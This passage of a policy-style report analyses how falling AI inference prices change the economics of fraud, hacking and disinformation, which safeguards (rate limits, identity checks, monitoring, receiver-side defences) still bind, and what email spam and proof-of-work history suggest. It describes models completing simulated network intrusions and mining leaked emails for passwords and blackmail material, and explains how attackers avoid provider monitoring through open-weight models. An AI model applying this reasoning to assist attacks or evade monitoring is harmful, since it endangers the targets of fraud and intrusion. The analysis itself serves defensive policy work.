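# How falling inference prices change AI misuse, and which safeguards survive

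## How the price of inference enters a misuse threat model

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, as opposed to training it. Providers bill for it in tokens, units of text that average about three-quarters of a word, and usually publish a list price per million tokens. The price at fixed capability, meaning the lowest price for a given level of performance, has fallen steeply since 2020. The drop applies to all buyers, including firms that use models to answer customers' emails and fraudsters who use them to write to those customers.

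Whether the fraudster then does more harm depends on the total cost of the fraud, of which tokens are one part. Security researchers study such questions with a threat model, a description of who might attack, with what resources, by what route and to what end. The traditional model has one attacker, who keeps trying until something works, and one victim, who must therefore block every possible attack. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) points out that this model cannot describe the internet. Its two billion users did not face anywhere near two billion attackers, and most people escaped regular harm despite ignoring most precautions. Herley instead modelled an attacker who wants money and has to make a profit on average.

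In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) consider this attacker using large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text. They assume a capable criminal group that can run or query the best models but is short of money and human time. They exclude states, which they assume already have the resources they need.

### When an attempt pays

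For an attacker of this kind, a single attempt is worth making if

p·v > i + o + q·F

where p is the success rate, v the value of a success, i the cost of inference for the attempt and o all its other costs. The last term is the expected penalty: the chance of detection, q, multiplied by what detection costs the attacker, F. The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Since utility need not be money, the inequality also covers a propagandist or a saboteur, though nobody can put a figure on v for them with much confidence.

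The cost o is easy to underrate. Herley insists that it includes the cost of finding victims worth attacking and of turning access into money. Stolen bank passwords are the standard example. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so the thief needs a money mule, a person who accepts the reversible transfer and sends on an irreversible one. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before they start to bounce, so the business is limited by the supply of mules rather than passwords.

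The same term includes a share of any set-up cost. Carlini and colleagues write the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building a way to exploit it. If that cost is K and the profit per victim is m, the attacker needs more than K/m victims to make a profit. This is why criminals have preferred software with ten million users to software with ten thousand, which is cheaper to break but not a thousand times cheaper.

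Dividing the inequality by v gives the break-even success rate, the lowest rate at which an attempt pays for itself:

p* = (i + o + q·F) / v

As a hypothetical example, if an attempt costs ten cents in total and brings in $500 when it works, the attacker breaks even at one success in 5,000. Anything that makes attempts cheaper lowers this rate, which can make sloppier attacks on less promising targets profitable. Unreliable output also hurts a criminal less than it hurts an honest business. Carlini and colleagues observe that if a tenth of attempts fail because the model reported a nonexistent flaw, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the value.

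### The inference share

How far the break-even rate falls when tokens get cheaper depends on the inference share, s, the fraction of an attack's total cost that goes on running the model. Suppose the price falls k-fold and nothing else changes. Inference then costs s/k of the old total, everything else still costs 1 − s of it, and the new total is the old one multiplied by

1 − s + s/k

A tenfold cut in inference prices makes an attack 9% cheaper if inference is 10% of its cost, and 81% cheaper if inference is 90%. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of real attacks. Even free inference would reduce the first attack's cost by only 10%. Each further price cut also saves a smaller percentage. After one tenfold cut, inference is only 47% of the second attack's cost, so another tenfold cut reduces the remaining cost by 43%.

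The formula's main weakness is that it holds the attacker's methods fixed. When tokens get cheaper, an attacker can give the model work that a person used to do, which shrinks o as well as i. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) estimated from reports about Russian operations that a hand-written social media post cost about 44 cents in wages, and that a generated one cost about a cent in inference with the models of the time. If nobody checks the generated text, inference is practically its whole marginal cost. If a person reviews each draft, the operator also pays wages. Musser assumed that reviewing is two to ten times as fast as writing. At six times, wages come to about seven cents a draft, and inference is about 12% of the total. A tenfold cut in the price of inference would therefore reduce the cost of text by about 90% without a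 reviewer, but by only about 11% with one. Whether an operator can do without the reviewer depends mostly on how reliable the model is, not on the price.

Published cost figures can leave out expenses other than inference, and an inference share calculated from them will be too high for anyone who has to pay those expenses. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares AI agents that attack and defend computer systems, counts model tokens and paid look-ups, such as $1.29 for a web domain's past registration records. It excludes servers, storage and human analysts' time.

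Some attacks use enough tokens to be expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which cost $12,500 for Anthropic's model Mythos, according to *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026). If one attempt in ten worked at that price (again, an assumed figure), a success would have to bring in more than $125,000 for the attacker to profit, even with no other expenses. A tenfold price cut would lower that threshold to $12,500, making many small firms worth attacking. Real networks would probably be harder to attack, since AISI's simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

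### Five safeguards

Each safeguard against misuse acts on some term of the inequality. Price is itself a safeguard, although nobody designed it as one. It sets i, so it weakens as tokens get cheaper. Rate limits cap how much one account can use in a given time, and spending caps limit how much it can spend. Neither raises the price of a token, but both force a high-volume attacker to use many accounts, so their effectiveness depends on the cost of each additional account.

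KYC ("know your customer") means checking a customer's identity before or while serving them. It raises F by making accounts harder to obtain and attaching a name to misuse. Monitoring, the automatic or human inspection of model use to detect abuse, raises q. Receiver-side safeguards, such as spam filters, software patches and bank checks on unusual transfers, operate at the target or along the path to the money. They lower p or v whichever model the attacker used.

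Rate limits, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and monitoring apply only to people who use a provider's service. None of them apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Musser calculated that monitoring can raise an attacker's costs by no more than the attacker saves by using the monitored model instead of the next best option. If the only alternative is writing by hand, ideal monitoring could add at most about $3.5 million to the cost of ten million posts. If an open model performs 90% as well as the monitored one, and both produce usable text more than half the time, that maximum falls below $250,000.

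Downloaded models still cost money to run, however. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that even a thief who steals a model's parameters has to pay for inference, which at large scale can cost more than training the model did. Price therefore still limits an attacker whom no provider can monitor, at least while the bill is large.

Receiver-side safeguards do not depend on the provider, but cheaper inference can make them inadequate even when they work as well as before. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack that costs c and brings in b when it succeeds becomes unprofitable once the defender blocks more than 1 − c/b of attempts. If the attack costs a tenth of its reward, the defender has to block more than 90% of attempts, and if the cost falls to a hundredth of the reward, more than 99%.

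### Volume, ability and materials

Price matters most for attacks whose success depends on the number of attempts, such as fraud or probing many networks for a weak point. Each attempt is unlikely to work, so the attacker has to make many. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, call the gain from AI in such cases throughput uplift. They distinguish it from capability uplift, which lets people mount attacks they couldn't mount before. They tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, of which it solved 11, and concluded that the models of early 2025 mainly added speed and scale. Newer models are far more capable, so the balance between the two has very likely shifted.

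Falling inference prices barely change the cost of making a biological weapon, which depends mostly on skill, materials and a laboratory. A thousand pages of advice is about 700,000 tokens, which costs less than $100 even at $125 per million, the rate implied by the Mythos figure above. A tenfold price cut would save the attacker about $80. The inference share is therefore close to zero and the multiplier close to one. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, makes the related point that someone who used AI to design a pathogen might need very little computing to cause a catastrophe, but would still need access to a laboratory to produce the pathogen. The useful controls are on laboratories and ingredients.

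The line between volume and ability is not fixed, because models do better on many problems when they reason for longer or make more attempts. Ord suggests as a rule of thumb that using ten times the inference improves a model about as much as using five times the compute in its initial training. The gain is greatest where a machine can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and many of the techniques reach a plateau. Cheaper tokens could therefore make some difficult intrusions affordable for attackers while helping much less with laboratory work. The effect of inference on ability also complicates regulation that defines dangerous models by training compute, as the EU's AI Act does at 10^25 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that such thresholds are useful for a first screening but insufficient on their own.

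### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper computing helps leading developers as well as newcomers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more actors can reach it. In the paper's example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance over time, so the best-funded actors also advance. By the time a smaller company can build a system with some dangerous ability, the leading developer probably has a system with the next one. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time society has to prepare, between an ability's first appearance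 and its spread, the critical period.

They study the cost of training and assume, for simplicity, that each actor can use only models it has trained itself. Most misusers instead rent or download a model, so they gain an ability as soon as somebody sells or releases a model that has it, and the price of inference then determines how much they can afford to use it. The access effect therefore still applies and probably works faster, especially since, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes, costs have fallen most steeply for running trained models, not for training them. The performance effect also applies, but in a changed form. A rich buyer can pay for a better model, more reasoning on each problem and more copies running at once. But a developer pays for training once, before the first use, while an attacker pays for inference at every attempt, so a high inference cost limits the number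 of attempts rather than keeping people out altogether, as a high training cost does.

Both effects were visible in July 2026, when the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, after the evaluators had given it initial access to the network. Moonshot later released the parameters, so outsiders can now run the model on their own machines. Even so, the joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent leading models.

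The value of such a lead depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model brings no practical benefit and the followers catch up. A scam email that already convinces its reader is presumably near such a ceiling. Searching for software flaws is more like a contest, where it matters a good deal which side has the better model.

### Three hypotheses

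It is still unclear which of these forces dominates in practice. There are three rival hypotheses. To help decide between them, we can ask of any real attack what share of the attacker's cost was inference and which safeguard stopped or limited the harm.

The first hypothesis is that cost was a real barrier to attackers and that this barrier is disappearing. Attackers have had to choose between reaching many people crudely and reaching a few with care. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, calls the crude attacks scalable because their cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, while careful attacks take effort for every victim. A pet's name may open the occasional bank account, but *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.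 A language model can do such research for the price of its tokens. Carlini and colleagues gave models half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. One model found over 600 passwords, where a conventional tool found about 300. Without human help, a model also found evidence of an executive's affair, which a blackmailer could use. The cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100 for the whole archive, against $1.50 for the conventional tool, and the extra expense paid off only if a password was worth more than 40 cents. Falling token prices lower that threshold, so on this hypothesis more such attacks will become worthwhile over time.

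Evidence also suggests that cost used to shape what attackers did. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted that because building an exploit has a high fixed cost, mass attackers would be slow to exploit new flaws and would tend to use only the easy ones. Data on two million recorded attack signatures supported this. If the hypothesis is right, attacks should become more numerous and more tailored as inference prices fall, especially where inference is most of the cost.

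Under the second hypothesis, the main barriers to misuse were always something other than the price of inference. Puri estimated the computing needed for disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns and found that nearly all of them would run on consumer hardware, which suggests that computing was no longer the scarce input. Musser acknowledges that maintaining a network of fake accounts may cost more than writing the posts. Herley shows that even finding the right victims is hard. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20, the attacker must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. Cheaper inference lowers that ratio only in proportion to the fall in the attack's total cost. For the two attacks in the earlier arithmetic, the tenfold price cut would lower it from 500 to 455 if inference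 is 10% of the cost, and to 95 if it is 90%.

Herley's work supports both hypotheses. He argues that cost is the main thing limiting attackers, and also that much of the cost lies in choosing victims and cashing out. The disagreement is therefore over which of these costs a model can take over. A model can look up the name of a victim's dog and write to potential money mules, but it cannot be a mule itself. If the second hypothesis is right, inference's share of an attack's cost should be small, and the safeguards that hold should be those that apply where attackers collect and move the money.

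The third hypothesis is that cheap inference helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers. A software maker can search its own code for flaws before release, perhaps with a better model than any criminal has, and a single patch protects every user who installs it. Heim and Pilz expect that leading developers could find flaws this way before weaker models exploit them. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* argues that to harden a system, defenders must spend more tokens on finding its flaws than attackers will. If both sides pay the same price, a price cut increases the number of tokens each can buy by the same proportion, and a large software company can still outspend most criminal groups.

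Not every defender is a large software company, and Puri notes that many firms lack the money and staff to put defences in place. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) raises a subtler objection, using an economic model in which the attacker's AI both directly makes breaches more likely and erodes the target's defences. Adding defences gives that AI more to erode, so the defender's own spending raises the attacker's return on AI. Defence may still win, but by less than the defender's spending would suggest. Evidence that it is winning would be flaws that defenders found and patched before anyone used them, and attacks that failed because the target was also running a model.

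## What has happened to inference prices since 2020

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 at $60 per million input tokens (those a customer sends to the model). In February 2025 Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, cost $0.10. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) describes this as a 600-fold fall, which works out at about fourfold a year. Other estimates of the annual fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold, and by one measure the cost of using the best models has risen.

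The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Some track list prices, while others track the price of a fixed level of capability. The cost of a completed task also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds. The tenfold cut in the earlier examples is therefore realistic for some attackers but far from it for others.

### List prices and fixed capability

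Du collected 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into an economy tier (under $0.50 per million input tokens), a middle tier ($0.50 to $5) and a flagship tier (above $5). For each tier Du fitted the curve

P(t) = P₀ · e^(−λt)

where t is time in years and P₀ is the starting price. The half-life, the time in which the price halves, is then ln 2/λ. It came to 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for the middle tier, both faster than the two years of Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for computer chips. For flagship models the curve explained only 3% of the variation in prices, so there was practically no trend.

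These half-lives probably understate how fast a buyer's costs fall. The tiers depend partly on price, so a model that drops from $6 to $4 leaves the flagship tier instead of pulling its average down. Economy models in 2026 are also much better than those in 2023, and list prices don't reflect that improvement.

In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI instead held performance constant, tracking the price of matching well-known models' scores on six standard tests. Matching GPT-3's score on a general-knowledge test cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $0.07 in October 2024, a fall of more than 850-fold. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year.

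The top of that range is based on only four models, released between May and December 2024. Over those seven months, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the science questions fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12, the steepest decline in the data. The annual rate assumes that the price would have kept falling at the same pace for a full year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest drops were recent and might not last.

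*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a later report from the same organisation, gives a lower average. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that the cost of a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Du's economy-tier list prices took a year to fall 47%. In the report's best-known example, the cost fell much faster than the report's average. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, the same science test, for $0.30 a question. By mid-2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, a fall that *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts at roughly 725-fold.

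### Tokens per task

Roodman's figures are costs per question, not per token, and the difference has become important. Reasoning models such as o3 write out long chains of working before they answer, and agents, which carry out a job in many steps, use more tokens still. The cost of a completed task is

(price per token × tokens per attempt) / success rate

If the price per token falls tenfold but the newer model uses five times as many tokens, the buyer saves only half. In the attacker's inequality from the previous section, i is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, so a lower token price reduces i only if token use grows by a smaller factor than the price falls.

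Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for this by calculating the cost of running whole benchmarks. They recovered old token prices from archived web pages and multiplied the cheapest provider's price at each date by the number of tokens each model used on the test. They then estimated the yearly change in the cost of reaching a given score, using only models that offered a better score or a lower price than their predecessors. Between April 2024 and November 2025, that cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on a mathematics benchmark.

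They say their rates are far below the top of Epoch AI's range because they count the extra tokens that newer models use, leave out the market's earliest years, and have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Their margins of error are wide. The 90% interval for mathematics runs from about a fivefold fall to a 26-fold fall, which includes Roodman's 13-fold. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, they had only 13 usable price points, and the interval runs from a moderate price rise to a 32-fold fall.

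The averages also hide large differences between levels of ability. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The price of an ability seems to fall fastest soon after it first appears, and slowly once models have done it well for years and it is already cheap.

The cost of using the best available model, by contrast, rose. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it increased between threefold and 18-fold a year, although only a handful of models set a record on each benchmark. They explain that if tokens become ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as many, setting the record costs ten times more. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on the reasoning test ARC-AGI.

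| Quantity | Source | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price, economy tier | Du | 2020–2026 | 1.9-fold fall |
| List price, middle tier | Du | 2020–2026 | 1.6-fold fall |
| List price, flagship tier | Du | 2020–2026 | no clear trend |
| Token price for a fixed score | Epoch AI | 2021–2025 | 9- to 900-fold fall |
| Cost per question for a fixed score | Roodman | 2023–2026 | 13-fold fall |
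| Cost of a benchmark for a fixed score | Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold fall |
| Cost of a benchmark with the best model | Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | 3- to 18-fold rise |

An attacker with a fixed budget cannot keep paying that rising cost, so gets only part of the progress seen in record scores. When Gundlach and colleagues held spending constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. The difference was much smaller in programming and mathematics. If the sparse programming data can be trusted, people on small budgets have gained most in the skills closest to hacking.

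### Software, chips and profit margins

Better software and model design account for most of the decline. Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can host, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. With these models, the cost of achieving a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year in both science and mathematics. Chips of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.4, which leaves a roughly threefold annual decline from software and design. With closed models included, the cost for mathematics fell 11.7-fold a year. Shrinking profit margins probably explain part of the difference.

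Du attributes nearly all of the decline to technology other than hardware, but uses a cruder method. The estimate is whatever the measured inputs don't explain, so it may also include changes in profit margins. One clear example of the technical changes is the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network to process each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built one with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion at a time, which cuts the computation per token about 18-fold.

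Competition has also lowered prices. Du's statistical test shows a break in the price series in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5, against $30 for the original GPT-4, and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered a reasoning model at $0.55, while OpenAI charged $15 for its own. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models had reflected market power rather than cost. This conclusion assumes that DeepSeek was not selling at a loss.

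The causes of falling prices matter for misuse because some of them can reverse. Providers can restore their margins and chips can become more expensive, but an efficient open-weight model stays efficient for everyone who has downloaded it.

### The price cuts of 2026

The average price that customers paid rose in early 2026 before it fell. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks more than 300 models and weights each model's price by usage. The index launched in December 2025, nearly doubled (信報, *AI行情乍現令人不安訊號*, 2026), and peaked in late May at $2.07 per million tokens. On 31 August it fell to 97 cents, its lowest value until then (财联社, *Token支出指数，自峰值已腰斩*, 2026). In October it was below $1 again, 54% under the peak (Phillips, *The AI boom has a new complication*, 2026). By 21 November it had dropped to 65 cents, after losing 18.5% in a week.

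A second index, from the corporate spending company Ramp, tracks what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. By October it had fallen 48% from its late-February peak of $1.22.

List-price cuts, mostly on cheaper models, explain part of this. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes the summer's changes. OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and the mid-range Terra from $2.50 to $2, but left the flagship, Sol, at $5. Google halved the price of Gemini 3.6 Flash to an introductory $0.75. Anthropic cancelled a planned increase for Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3. OpenAI's cuts therefore saved an attacker using Luna 80% on input but saved nothing for one who needed Sol. Sol cost five times as much as Luna before the cuts and 25 times as much afterwards.

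Customers also moved to cheaper models, which lowers the average price paid even if no provider changes its prices. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, cites Ramp figures showing that the most advanced models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Some customers moved to open-weight models. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues had found that open-weight models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models offered better value only at the highest prices.

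It is less clear how much open-weight models contributed to the drop. Ramp's index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so customers who left for open models cannot explain its fall, and Roytburg reports that just 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used open-source or Chinese models. Ramp's customers are American companies, however, and criminals have fewer reasons to avoid Chinese models. Open-weight models may have had a larger effect by forcing American AI companies to cut prices. An investment manager cited by 财联社 makes that argument about Kimi K3 and its Chinese competitors. The cuts were deep enough that OpenAI's finance chief described Luna as cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

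Discounts for cached input lowered the averages further. At each step, an agent resends much of the same material to the model. The provider can store the processed text and charge less for reusing it, around a tenth of the normal rate by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. For example, if 90% of an agent's tokens are cached at a tenth of the price, its average token costs 81% less than the list price. But the agent may still use far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question, so a whole job may not be cheaper even when the average price per token falls.

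For these reasons, both indexes show what the market pays for its current mix of work, not the price of a fixed level of capability. Silicon Data has warned against treating its index as a price tag.

### Rising chip rents and the chance of a reversal

While tokens became cheaper, the chips that produce them became more expensive to rent. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October. Reported prices vary with the measure used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts Nvidia's widely used H100 at $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October, against a median advertised rate of $3.53. In late November, Silicon Data's index put the H100 at $3.10 an hour, the older A100 at $1.64 and the newer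 B200 at $6.94.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, concludes that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge and that the gap is growing. If that is right, today's token prices depend on investors' money and could go back up.

Rising chip rents and falling token prices do not prove that providers sell tokens for less than they cost to produce. The chip cost of a token is the hourly rent divided by the number of tokens the chip produces in an hour. Suppose an H100 rented at $3.10 an hour serves a small model to many users at once and produces 2,000 tokens a second (an assumed figure). That is 7.2 million tokens an hour, at 43 cents per million. If the rent rises 21%, the cost rises to 52 cents, but software that doubles the output then cuts it to 26 cents. Software improves about threefold a year, so rents can rise quite a lot while tokens still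 become cheaper to produce. Providers also pay for training and borrowing, so a company can lose money overall even if its token prices cover running costs.

Some price increases are still likely. Google's introductory Flash rates double on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidentially for stock-market listings in the summer, which gives them a reason to show profits. But if the price of a given capability is falling 13-fold a year, a doubling reverses only a little over three months of decline. Prices for the same capability won't return to 2023 levels, because the software gains that lowered them won't disappear.

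OpenAI's prices barely affect an attacker who has already downloaded a suitable model. That attacker pays to rent chips or, if they own the hardware, mainly for electricity. The RAND estimates mentioned earlier suggest that nearly all disinformation and voice-cloning campaigns would run on consumer machines. If chip rents rise by a fifth, the cost of inference on rented chips also rises by a fifth.

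A small attacker who runs a model privately may leave a rented chip idle most of the time, while a provider fills its chips with requests from many customers. Idle time raises the attacker's cost per token. In the example above, tokens cost $4.31 per million instead of $0.43 if the chip is in use only a tenth of the time. High-volume attackers can keep their chips busy, so a rise in providers' prices would affect them least.

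A long squeeze could still slow the release of new open-weight models if their developers ran short of money. Attackers would then wait longer for new abilities but keep the ones they have. For abilities that open-weight models already provide, higher prices would therefore restore little of the protection that high costs once gave.

### Which price matters to which attacker

For fraud, spam and other high-volume attacks, the relevant price is that of the cheapest adequate model. Output tokens cost five to six times as much as input tokens, but Luna can still write a 500-word message for less than a tenth of a cent. Attackers who buy through resellers may pay less than the list price. Another tenfold price cut would save under a dollar per thousand messages, which matters only to attackers who earn very little from each one.

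Difficult intrusions require one of the few models that can complete them. A cheaper model doesn't save the attacker money if it almost never finishes. The UK's AI Security Institute allows 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network. Those tokens would cost $65 at Silicon Data's November average price, but they cost $12,500 with Mythos.

An attacker who can wait will eventually pay much less. If its price fell 13-fold a year, the $12,500 attempt would cost about $960 after one year and $74 after two. But that rate comes from exams and games, and the programming results are too uncertain to show whether it holds for hacking. Waiting also gives defenders time to find and patch the flaws that today's best models can discover. An attacker who wants to reach those flaws first has to pay the frontier price, which has not been falling.

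## Email spam and AI-written submissions: what happens when sending is nearly free

Spammers have paid almost nothing per message for decades. Advertising by post costs roughly $250 to $1,000 per thousand recipients, while in 2008 a spammer could reportedly hire someone to send a million emails for under $80. Spam is therefore an early test of what happens when one cost of misuse nearly disappears, and researchers have measured most of its stages, from delivery to payment.

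### What a spam campaign earned

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured the conversion rate of spam, the share of emails that lead to a sale. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers controlled by one operator). Storm's master servers sent instructions through intermediate machines to "workers", which sent the emails. The researchers ran eight of the intermediate machines and changed the links in the instructions to send anyone who clicked to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy showed an error page at the checkout, and the researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale. The experiment created no extra spam, because the workers would otherwise have received their instructions through another machine.

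Over 26 days, the worker bots received instructions to send 347.6 million pharmacy emails. About 82.7 million reached a mail server, 10,522 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails. The attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at around $7,000 a day. They warned against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns, and with only 28 attempted purchases, the rate could have been about a third higher or lower by chance.

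The revenue works out at $7.86 per million emails, and the pharmacy probably kept about half. A spammer who paid $80 per million for delivery would have needed one sale in about 610,000 emails to break even, 20 times the actual rate. Since the campaign continued, Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were sending the emails for their own profit. Their main cost would then have been building and maintaining the botnet, which the researchers guessed took the labour of two or three good programmers. So although sending was very cheap, only people with their own botnet could make money from this kind of spam.

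Storm's costs included no inference, because it varied its messages by filling in templates. Even now, having a language model write every email separately would be too expensive for this business. At the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest OpenAI model in the previous section, a million 50-word messages would cost roughly $70 to $80, nearly 20 times the spammer's share of the revenue. A spammer could instead have the model write one template and reuse it.

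Most of the harm from such advertising comes from its volume, which uses up network capacity and the time of people who never buy anything. Storm also sent fraudulent emails that offered an electronic postcard and tricked recipients into installing the botnet's software. In the researchers' harmless version, 541 people ran the program, about one for every 229,000 emails. The real campaigns could have added an estimated 3,500 to 8,500 machines to the botnet each day.

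### Charging senders in computing time

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making email more expensive to send by requiring the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each message. Adam Back later independently invented a similar system, Hashcash. In Hashcash, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable string of digits. It keeps changing the number until the output begins with a required number of zeros. Finding an output that begins with n binary zeros takes 2ⁿ tries on average, but the recipient can check it with a single calculation. Including the address and time prevents a spammer from using one solution for many emails.

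Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard a proof-of-work puzzle would have to be to stop spammers without hindering legitimate senders. They worked out from estimates of global traffic that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists.

Laurie and Clayton first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each machine costs about $1 a day to run, and the spammer wants to earn another $1 a day from it. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return if spam became scarcer. At that price, a machine earns the required $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so to limit a machine to 2,000 emails, each puzzle must take about 43 seconds.

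They considered a second calculation more realistic, because many spammers use other people's machines. They assumed that spammers controlled a million hijacked computers and that the aim was to cut spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email, or 250 million messages a day. To limit each machine to 250 messages a day, every message would have to require a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve.

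| | Spammer buys machines | Spammer hijacks machines |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with an average legitimate sender | 8 times, allowing for the spammer's faster hardware | 4 times |
| Customers of a British internet provider above that multiple | 0.6% | 1.6% |

The last row understates the burden on legitimate senders, because many people turn on their computers shortly before writing, while spammers can solve puzzles around the clock. Laurie and Clayton looked at hourly instead of daily sending and found that the scheme would inconvenience 5% to 13% of legitimate users, depending on the limit. They concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email was not viable.

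Kanich and colleagues' later measurements weaken Laurie and Clayton's first calculation, which used a response rate of about 0.003% from newspaper reports. That is some 370 times the rate for Storm's pharmacy emails. At Storm's revenue per email, a bought machine would have to send about 127,000 emails a day to cover its $1 daily running cost. A 0.7-second puzzle would keep it below that number, and hardly anyone else would notice the delay. But the same puzzle would let a hijacked machine send over 120,000 emails a day, and a million such machines needed to send only 47,000 each to produce all the spam of 2004. The case against Hashcash therefore depends mainly on hijacked machines, whose owners pay for the electricity.

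In a mailing-list reply, Back (2004) argued that senders should have to solve a puzzle only when they first contact someone. Since much email is between people who already know each other, that puzzle could be much harder. He still expected spam to continue and at best become better targeted, as paper junk mail had despite the cost of printing and postage. He also saw no easy solution for online shops, which often write to new customers. Laurie (2004) granted in response that such variants could change the figures but said they brought their own complications. He claimed only that the puzzles could not be a complete solution.

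In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), Liu proposed combining the puzzles with sender reputation, giving hard puzzles to new senders and known spammers and easy ones to senders with a clean record. In Liu's simulation, a spam message took 349 seconds of computing on average and a legitimate one about 52. But Liu assumed that a filter could recognise spam with 99% accuracy. A provider with such a filter could block the spam directly, so the puzzles add fairly little.

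Email senders were never generally required to solve Hashcash-style puzzles, despite considerable optimism about the idea. In a 2018 message to a cryptography mailing list, Clayton recalled that in 2004 Bill Gates was promising to solve spam within months, once Microsoft's version caught on. Liu noted in 2007 that few had adopted the idea.

### Filters and sender reputation

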